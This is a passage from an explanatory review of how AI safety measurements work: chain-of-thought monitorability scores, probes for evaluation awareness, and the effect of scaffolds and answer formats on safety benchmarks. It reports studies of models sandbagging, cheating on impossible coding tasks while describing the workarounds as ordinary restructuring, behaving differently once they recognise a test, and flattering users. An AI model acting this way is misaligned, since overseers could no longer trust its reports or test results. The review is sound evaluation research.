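A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A score of 0.25 is therefore no better than chance, although it may look like partial success.

Because g-mean² depends on where the monitor sets its threshold, it can fall even if the monitor's discrimination stays the same. In this hypothetical example, a new prompt only makes a monitor stricter:

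| | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| g-mean² | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A lab that changed its monitor's prompt between two model releases could mistake the drop of 0.15 for a loss of monitorability, because a more lenient prompt could lower the score just as much by reducing the monitor's sensitivity.

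### Crediting a monitor when the cause is uncertain

Intervention tests have an extra difficulty, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused, but they can run each question many times and estimate the minimum share. If p₀ is the rate of the hinted answer without the hint and p₁ the rate with it, then:

total effect = p₁ − p₀

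minimum share caused by the hint = total effect / p₁

Suppose a model answers B in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% of runs with it. The total effect is 60 percentage points, so the hint caused at least 0.60/0.80, or 75%, of the B answers in the runs with the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor by dividing the share of these answers that the monitor attributes to the hint by this minimum, and caps the score at 1. A monitor that attributes 60% of the B answers to the hint would score 0.60/0.75, or 0.8.

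This rule is very easy to satisfy when the hint has little effect. If the hint raises the rate of B from 20% to 25%, the minimum share is 20%, so a monitor can get a perfect score by flagging one in five B answers, even if it flags the wrong ones. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) rederives OpenAI's score to make its assumptions explicit, and adds a version that requires the reasoning to reveal an influence only if the model needed that reasoning to reach its answer. The same chains of thought could score differently on the two versions.

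### The 2026 filter for noisy items

A hint that has no effect can lower a good monitor's score. By chance, the model may give the hinted answer slightly more often with the hint than without it. The test then treats some of those answers as caused by the hint and penalizes a monitor that correctly finds no influence. OpenAI's original rule kept every item with a positive estimated effect. When the true effect is zero, roughly half of estimates are positive, so the rule kept many items that measured only noise.

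Guan and colleagues found that this had produced a misleading result in their own work. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), g-mean² seemed to fall late in a training run, while the average effect of the intervention shrank towards zero. When the researchers read samples by hand, they saw that many of the wrong answers were not the one the hint had suggested. The model was often just making mistakes, and the monitor lost points for not flagging them as sandbagging.

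OpenAI's new filter, published in April 2026, uses 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without for each item. It randomly selects 18 runs from each group to decide whether the item counts, and uses the other 12 from each to calculate the score. An item qualifies if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error. Using the same runs for both steps would favour items with lucky estimates and carry those estimates into the score. If fewer than 10% of items qualify, OpenAI doesn't report a result. The late part of the sandbagging run fell below that limit, so the apparent drop disappeared from the reported results.

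Only hints with a large effect pass the filter. If the hinted answer appears in 4 of the 18 selection runs without the hint, it must appear in at least 10 of 18 with the hint. A hint that reliably shifts answers by 10 or 15 percentage points will usually be excluded, although a lab might well want to know whether a monitor can detect an influence of that size.

The qualifying items also differ between tested models, because a hint that sways one model may hardly affect another. Two models can therefore have the same g-mean² on nominally the same test even though they were scored on different questions. A lab could compare them on the items that qualify for both, though there might be few of them.

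Scores from different groups are comparable only if the groups use the same filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, adopted OpenAI's two-stage filter with 30 responses per condition. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also uses g-mean², but includes cases where the intervention changed the model's output in as few as 5% of instances.

### How much of the score comes from the monitor

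When OpenAI used several monitors on the same GPT-5 Thinking model, more capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that reason did better with more time to reason. An upgraded monitor could therefore raise the reported monitorability of a model that hasn't changed. Monitorability results also depend on what the tested model is asked. In preliminary tests, OpenAI asked models afterwards whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, and the reasoning they wrote in response made monitoring more accurate.

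*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) shows how a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs. A jury of three OpenAI models judged whether analyses of security flaws in code were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. It chose the right label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while always choosing "correct" would have been right for 53%.

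Across three tested models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Li and colleagues then tried a stricter rubric that required quoted code as evidence for each condition of a vulnerability. With this rubric, the jury labelled almost no analysis correct, so it was stricter but still unreliable. The task is difficult, but two humans agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.56), while the kappa between the jury and either human was about 0.15.

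In another of their experiments, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success wasn't evidence that the chain of thought had helped. A monitorability test therefore needs to include a monitor without access to the reasoning, for comparison. OpenAI's suite includes such a monitor, which is given only actions and outputs. In the 2025 results, it did much worse than monitors that could read the chain of thought.

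OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and found that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Sol was therefore monitoring its own reasoning as well as Astra's. This might have favoured Sol if it can interpret its own style of reasoning more easily, but the system card doesn't test this.

OpenAI read individual cases and traced some of the differences to the monitor. In coding tasks designed to be impossible without cheating, Astra scored lower than Sol when both wrote short chains of thought. OpenAI attributes this mostly to what the monitor counted as cheating, and partly to Astra's milder wording. Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. With longer chains of thought, Astra scored slightly higher, but only because the monitor raised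 false alarms about Sol's reasoning. In those runs, Sol had considered or temporarily tried suspicious methods, but the grader labelled the runs honest.

In a test of whether the model gets consent before acting, most of the misses that OpenAI reviewed came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the correct labels. Sometimes the user gave approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see, and other times the two differed on which file operation needed approval. So the score measures how closely two language models agree on a definition, as well as what the chain of thought reveals.

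Part of the decline comes from Astra's reasoning itself. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and that these often left out the evidence a monitor needs. A better monitor prompt can't recover that missing evidence. In two tests, one of destructive actions and one of answers to health questions, Astra's reasoning remained less monitorable even at matched lengths.

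### Disputed labels and limited coverage

The impossible coding tasks also assume that no honest solution can pass all the checks, so the test labels any solution that passes as cheating. But the limits on running time or code length are scaled down from an existing solution, and models sometimes write honest code that meets them. If the limit is absurdly low, a model may instead treat it as a typo, change it and explain why, which may or may not count as cheating depending on the definition.

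Wrong labels lower the score of an accurate monitor. Suppose 20 runs pass all the checks, but 5 contain honest solutions. A monitor that flags the 15 cases of cheating and none of the 5 honest runs has a measured sensitivity of 0.75 instead of 1. With a specificity of 0.9, its g-mean² is 0.68 when it should be 0.90. Process tests can also mislabel a run if the model finds a valid solution that the experts didn't list.

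A more basic objection is that many of the tests don't involve misconduct. A monitor that can tell whether a model used a hint, or which theorem it applied, may still fail to recognise sabotage. OpenAI keeps these neutral tests because better-aligned models may misbehave too rarely for other tests to measure anything, but it says that how well the neutral tests predict real failures is an open question. Averaging across the suite can also hide a serious weakness. In 2025, OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, but scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

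## Can the choice of prompt reverse a finding about evaluation awareness?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than with real users, which would make its safety score misleading. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers often look for this ability in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the wording of the prompts used in this measurement can change whether larger models look more or less aware of tests than smaller ones.

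There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But telling a model that its response will be graded and telling it that the situation is real can have similar effects. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave HarmBench requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real.

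### How researchers build a probe direction

The measurement starts with two sets of prompts, one framed as a test and the other as ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs with wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". Researchers run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract the averages:

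probe direction = average activations on test prompts − average activations on ordinary prompts

A new prompt's score is a single number, the projection of its activations onto this direction. If the direction captures the difference between tests and ordinary use, test prompts should score higher.

AUROC measures how well these numbers separate the two kinds of prompt. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An AUROC of 0 would also be perfect separation, with the order reversed. Noël therefore uses the distance from 0.5 and takes the best layer:

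awareness score = highest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across the layers

The score ranges from 0 to 0.5. Noël calculated it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public test set. Half of the prompts are multiple-choice questions written as tests, and half are requests from real users.

Anthropic also used directions of this kind when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Its researchers shifted the model's activations along several directions, some of them built from contrasting phrases about fictional and real scenarios, and the model then mentioned less often that it was being tested.

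Two studies used the awareness score to test whether larger models are better at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and concluded that awareness grows predictably with size. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size is +0.60 in Chaudhary's data and about −0.55 in Manek's.

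### The same models with 36 pairs of framings

Noël wrote six test framings, including a benchmark, a certification and a red-team exercise, and six framings of ordinary use. Noël paired each test framing with each ordinary one, giving 36 pairs, and built a direction from every pair for each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The task text was identical in every framing, so only the framing could make the directions differ.

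The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across pairs. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs below use the same test framing, in which human supervisors watch the model for misconduct, and differ only in how they frame ordinary use.

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
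| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could report that awareness grows with model size if they used the agent framing, or that it shrinks if they used the private chat. The negative correlation for the private chat comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score.

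The wide range of correlations isn't strong evidence by itself, because each correlation comes from only four models. If scores were normally distributed and unrelated to model size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely with four models, and 36 independent correlations would usually cover most of that range. Noël provides better evidence by splitting the 400 test prompts into random halves and calculating the trend on each half. Across the 36 pairs of framings, the trends in the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.87 for the full set. A pair of framings that produces a rising trend on some test prompts will therefore usually produce one on others, so the trend depends on the framing and isn't an accident of which test prompts Noël used.

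Noël repeated the experiment with two other model families and again found both positive and negative correlations. Positive correlations were more common there, making up 67% of the pairs for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. With OLMo-2, a researcher who picked one pair at random would get a negative correlation about one time in six.

Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary and Manek to framing, because both of their correlations fall inside the range from the Qwen2.5 experiment. But that range covers 96% of all possible correlations, so almost any two results would fall inside it. The two studies may have used the same prompts, since both describe a contrastive set of 203 items and follow the method of Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Chaudhary and Manek also tested different models, which could explain the disagreement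 without any difference in framing. Noël's experiment shows that framing can reverse the trend, but not that it did so in these two studies.

Technical details could also have contributed. Noël wrote 12 versions of the measurement that fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to include and which tokens to average. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other source. At one point in the project, encoding line breaks differently reversed the sign of a main result.

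### How much of the score comes from the model

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a statistical method that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the researcher's choices. Kishore (2026) explains its main terms in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* The object of measurement is whatever the scores should distinguish, here the models. A facet is a condition the researcher could reasonably have chosen differently, such as the framing or the test items. If researchers score every model with every framing on every block of test items, they can estimate how much of the variance comes from each source.

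These estimates show how reliably an average over k framings and n blocks of items would rank the models:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × items)/n + V(rest)/(k × n)]

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and each V is a variance:

- V(model) is the variance between the models' average scores, which is what the researcher wants to measure.
- V(model × framing) shows how much the differences between models change with the framing. In the table above, the 0.5B model has the highest score with the private chat but the lowest with the agent.
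- V(model × items) shows how much those differences change with the block of test items.
- V(rest) is the remaining variation, including chance.

A framing that raised every model's score equally would not change the result of this formula, because the ranking would stay the same. The framing would matter if a lab compared the scores with a fixed threshold, and generalizability theory has a stricter coefficient for that purpose.

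For the four Qwen2.5 models, only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from the model. V(model × framing) was 13.4 times as large as V(model × items). If V(model) is set to 1, Noël's results imply values of about 46 for V(model × framing) and 3.4 for V(model × items), which makes it possible to compare two ways of improving the measurement:

- **Unlimited test items, one pair of framings:** the terms divided by n disappear, but the 46 remains. Reliability is 1/(1 + 46), or about 0.02.
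- **Unlimited framings, four blocks of items:** the terms divided by k disappear. Reliability is 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54.

Testing models under several framings averages out the differences that each framing introduces. Adding test items under a single framing only measures more precisely how the models compare under that framing.

Noël estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80, a common target, would take about nine framings if the models really differ as much as their published scores suggest. The published scores for these four models span 0.102, but their averages over Noël's framings span only 0.023. If the real differences are as small as Noël measured, no number of framings would be enough without more test items. The OLMo-2 results give a similar estimate of ten framings without the assumption about published scores.

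Nine may still be too low, because the 36 pairs are all drawn from the same 12 framings, so they aren't independent. When Noël analysed the test and ordinary framings as separate facets, the requirement rose to 56 test framings.

The model's share of the variance also differed between families. The table uses the same calculation for all three.

| Model family | Models | Variance due to the model | Reliability with one pair of framings |
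|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

All three reliabilities are far below 0.80, but they differ enough that 0.8% isn't a general figure for this kind of measurement. Reliability depends on the models as well as the method. If four sizes of Qwen2.5 are about equally aware of tests, even a good measurement would show little variance between them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that every reliability ratio has this weakness and recommends reporting the variance due to phrasing alongside the ratio.

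The choice of framings limits the result too. Noël designed them to cover different situations, and a private chat and an agent's job differ in more than whether anyone is testing the model. Kishore warns that rewording a prompt creates a different instrument if it changes what the prompt measures. Results from close paraphrases of one situation might agree much better than those from Noël's framings did, but the experiment didn't include any. It also used only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and its main results come from four models in one family.

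The same method can show how reliable a grader is. In a simulated example, Kishore had three models grade short texts with four versions of a prompt. Repeat runs with the same model and prompt agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94), but the reliability of a single model and prompt was only 0.74. Five repeat runs raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. For safety benchmarks, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates the reliability of a combined score at 0.251 (interval 0 to 0.88).

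### Format and the best-layer correction

A high awareness score may also reflect the format of the test prompts. Noël found that a classifier that only counts words could separate the 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" identified the multiple-choice questions, so a direction that responds to this format could score well without capturing anything about being tested.

As a control, Noël randomly swapped the labels within each pair of Manek's contrastive prompts. The resulting directions carried no information about testing, but their scores were still between 70% and 116% of the published ones for four Qwen2.5 models. A direction's score therefore has to be compared with the scores of these control directions rather than with zero.

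Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested how format affects a probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from chat requests. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when Devbunova rewrote them in a benchmark format, and it detected none of the tests written as conversation. Training it on tests and ordinary requests in both formats reduced the false alarms to 7.2% and raised detection of conversational tests to 100%. However, those conversational tests all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to detect their style rather than whether a prompt is a test.

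One published claim held up in Noël's reanalysis. Choosing the best layer inflates a score because some layers do well by chance, and larger models often have more layers to choose from. After Noël subtracted the expected inflation, the correlation in Chaudhary's data fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël couldn't apply the swapped-label control to this study because that would have required running all 15 models again. Two files in the data that the two groups released also seem to have their rows and columns swapped. It is still unclear which arrangement is correct, and the sign of one published trend depends on it.

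The evidence is weaker for Manek's main claim, that the layer with the best separation comes earlier in larger models. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across about a quarter of the model's layers, so the measurement is too imprecise to show such a shift.

### Asking models whether they are being tested

Noël's findings concern the measurement and leave open whether models notice tests, but there is other evidence that many do. In each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, Heidari and colleagues found a layer where a direction in the activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions didn't produce the same separation. When they shifted the activations of Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B and Qwen3-8B towards the test side, the models said more often that they were being tested. However, the test prompts came from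 benchmarks and the ordinary prompts came from chats, so format may account for part of the separation.

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in model size. On another set of questions, a neutral paraphrase significantly reduced the accuracy of 13 of 36 models and improved that of some others. Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant, so whether a model appears aware may depend on the measure used.

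Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, also asked models directly, but with several questions instead of one. They wrote or collected 20 questions about whether a transcript comes from a test. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best one. The model's score for a transcript is the share of those questions it answers with "test", and AUROC measures how well the scores separate tests from ordinary use. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

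A question that mentions testing may make a model more likely to answer "test". If this raises every transcript's score equally, AUROC doesn't change, which is why Li and colleagues use it. They acknowledge that the question might affect ambiguous transcripts more, and AUROC wouldn't correct for that.

Averaging over several questions makes the result less dependent on any one wording, but the study chose the best questions for each model separately. This makes sense for estimating the most a model can do, since a fixed set of questions, which earlier researchers had selected for GPT-4.1, lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. It also makes the models harder to compare, because each one answers different questions. The four open models in the study had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81, so a different choice of questions could easily change their order.

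Some of the 20 questions also measure different things. GPT-5.4 read transcripts of software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. It almost never answered "test" when asked whether the purpose was to complete a practical task or measure performance, but almost always did when asked whether the transcript came from a benchmark or from real use. Both answers are reasonable, because the benchmark is built from real programming problems. Averaging them would suggest that GPT-5.4 was unsure whether it was looking at a test, even though it answered each question consistently.

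## How much do answer format, scoring rule and agent scaffold matter?

Changing the answer format, scoring rule or agent scaffold can move one model's safety score by 20 percentage points or more, even when the average over several models hardly changes. Much of the evidence comes from David Gringras's experiment *Safety Under Scaffolding* (March 2026, revised in October). Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and main analysis, then gave four safety tests to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models gave 60,112 scored responses, answering both directly and through three scaffolds.

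- **BBQ** tests for social bias with questions about a short passage. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the right choice is "unknown".
- **TruthfulQA** asks about common misconceptions.
- **The sycophancy test** describes a user and their views, then asks for the model's opinion. The safe answer is the one that doesn't simply match the user's.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench** mix unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless requests that only look unsafe.

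BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, so a program can read the chosen letter. For XSTest and OR-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash graded whether the model had refused.

### Small averages and large effects

The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, in this case a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the task into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model (workers) answer them, and a final call (the reducer) combines the results.

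The table shows the change in the share of safe answers compared with direct calls, in percentage points.

| Test | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat scores less than 2 points apart as equivalent. On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met that standard, but the multi-agent average combines a clear loss on BBQ with a gain on TruthfulQA. The map-reduce average also depends on the mix of tests. TruthfulQA accounts for about 6 points of the 7.3-point average drop because it has the most questions and by far the largest drop.

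The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that depend on tools. Models called a tool in only about 24% of the ReAct runs with detailed records, and the scaffold calls the model again only after a tool call. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. When Opus is left out, the average loss under map-reduce falls to 5.6 points.

Gringras calculates that the scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of test explains 15.1%. The 0.5% covers only a scaffold's average effect across all models and tests, so opposite effects cancel out. DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points between the direct calls and the three scaffolds.

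### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Suppose a BBQ passage mentions that Robert and Margaret took the same maths exam, and the question is who did badly. The options are Robert, Margaret and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't give the results. Map-reduce could go wrong like this:

1. The first call receives the whole question and writes sub-questions, such as "Who is more likely to do badly in maths?"
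2. A worker receives only that sub-question. Nothing in its prompt offers "not answerable" as a choice, so it may name a person.
3. The reducer receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers. It may choose the person the worker named.

Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs, some of which started without answer options. Options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first call and 75 of the inputs to the reducer. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

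Gringras tested whether the missing options caused the lower scores by adding them to every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
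| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain much of the loss for four of the five models, but Llama 4's loss seems to have another cause. The estimated shares of the loss they explain are imprecise, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. Some of the recovery could also come from the added note rather than the options.

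A small test with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, supports the same explanation. LangChain's version of map-reduce shows every worker the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with that version and 28 points with Gringras's. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the problem. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step with the options in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

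The loss affects anyone who sends multiple-choice questions through this scaffold. But people rarely attach lettered options to their requests, so a lab can't assume that an agent would become less safe by the same amount in ordinary use.

### The critic's instructions

The multi-agent scaffold also lost points on BBQ, although it keeps the whole question. Its critic has instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't.

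In a follow-up with 300 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras compared three scaffolds that made the same four calls but had different review instructions. A minimal review changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. An aggressive check for bias lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2. It also raised the share of "unknown" responses from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions that the passage answered. An aggressive check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA accuracy, by up to 18.7 points.

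The number of calls was the same each time, so the instructions must account for most of the difference. The aggressive bias check made models answer "unknown" more often, whether or not the passage supported that answer, much as a stricter grader template produces more flags on harmless responses. A reader therefore can't predict a scaffold's effect just from the name "multi-agent scaffold".

### Opposite effects in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4

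On the sycophancy test, map-reduce hardly changed the average share of non-sycophantic answers, but it moved two models a long way in opposite directions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
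| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Putting Opus into this scaffold would raise its failure rate from about half of the items to about two thirds, but a developer who relied on the average would expect no change.

The sub-questions offer a possible explanation. Each item describes the user, and details such as political views hint at the answer the user would like. Gringras found that Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for 50% of the items, while Llama 4's did for 26%. When Opus's sub-questions included such details, 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%.

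Splitting the task may therefore have hidden the user's views from most of Llama 4's workers while repeating them to about half of Opus's. This evidence is only correlational, since the items where the details carried over may differ in other ways. The reducer also always receives the full description of the user.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. For comparison, Gringras used MMLU (a general knowledge exam) and a set of factual questions about AI.

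| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 came first with multiple-choice questions (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus came first with open-ended ones (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

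These differences combine changes in behaviour with changes in scoring. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash graded the open-ended ones with a separate rubric for each test. If the models were equally sycophantic in both formats, the grader could have created the whole 19.6-point gap by missing about 30% of the sycophantic answers and never marking other answers as sycophantic. To explain each model's gap this way, however, it would have had to miss 57% of Opus's sycophantic answers and only 7% of GPT-5.2's. Graders' errors vary between tested models, but a difference this large suggests that the models' behaviour changed too.

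If the grader were generally lenient, the score on the factual questions about AI should have changed, but it hardly did. There were only ten of these questions, though, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points. Human labels for the open-ended answers would show how much of each gap comes from the grader, but the study has none.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that format can change behaviour. It tested two 8-billion-parameter models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Both models refused some questions in open-ended form but almost none in the standard multiple-choice form. To find out why, the researchers kept the question and options fixed and added only an instruction to reply with a letter. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open-ended form, the probability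 that its reply began with the typical first word of a refusal fell from about 50% to 5%.

The researchers measured this probability the same way each time, so a difference in scoring can't explain the drop. A high score on such a test shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge with a user who asks an open question. The effect may differ in larger models.

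The position of a format instruction can also matter. SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, has a simulated user object to a model's answer and records whether the model gives in. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) moved the format instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 questions that two small models had both answered correctly, the change raised the rate of giving in by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B.

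A program scored these answers by exact match, which rules out grader error. The instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions, so position may not be the only cause. When the researchers moved an identically worded instruction in a free-text version, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 5.1 points less often and Qwen3-4B's rate didn't change.

The same audit overturned one of SycEval's conclusions for some models. SycEval found that models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer than after it. But in the two milder kinds of objection, the early version includes a specific answer, while the later version only expresses doubt. After Gupta and colleagues added a specific answer to the later version, models in three of five tests followed the user less often when the objection came first.

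### Refusals and letters that the rules misread

A rule that searches for refusal phrases can change a study's findings. The original version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used such a rule for XSTest and OR-Bench. When Gringras had Gemini 3 Flash grade the responses instead, the two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 responses. Keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings:

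- A measure of agreement fell by 28.6 points with keywords but didn't change with the grader.
- DeepSeek appeared to soften on borderline requests by 14.2 points with keywords. The grader found a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction.
- Keywords put the share of sub-calls that leaked information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% for the grader.
- Keywords sorted the models into three types of refusal behaviour. With the grader, the types remained distinct for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones.

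The fifth finding, that map-reduce made models less likely to refuse harmless requests, barely changed (13.7 points with the grader and 15.3 with keywords).

Scaffolds make keyword rules less reliable by producing more text. An agent may discuss a request at length before declining it, and the rule can misclassify that discussion as partial compliance. The grader is probably more reliable, but it is imperfect. Opus 4.6 agreed with about 95% of the grader's labels in a large sample, while GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49) in a sample of about 50.

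Scoring programs can misread multiple-choice answers too. In a side test of agent toolkits, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two toolkits on the factual questions about AI. One toolkit tended to produce long replies and the other single letters. The scoring program accepted any capital letter that stood alone, so it took the word "I" at the start of a long reply as the chosen option. Restricting the program to valid options reduced the gap to 15 points.

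Another bug left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. Models then chose "unknown" 0% of the time, which looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and raw replies, and notes that each false result had a plausible explanation.

How unreadable answers are scored also affects the size of a scaffold effect. With map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3% for direct calls. Map-reduce lowers Opus's score on the multiple-choice tests by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, and by 10.7 points if they are left out.

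### Prompt sensitivity that comes from scoring

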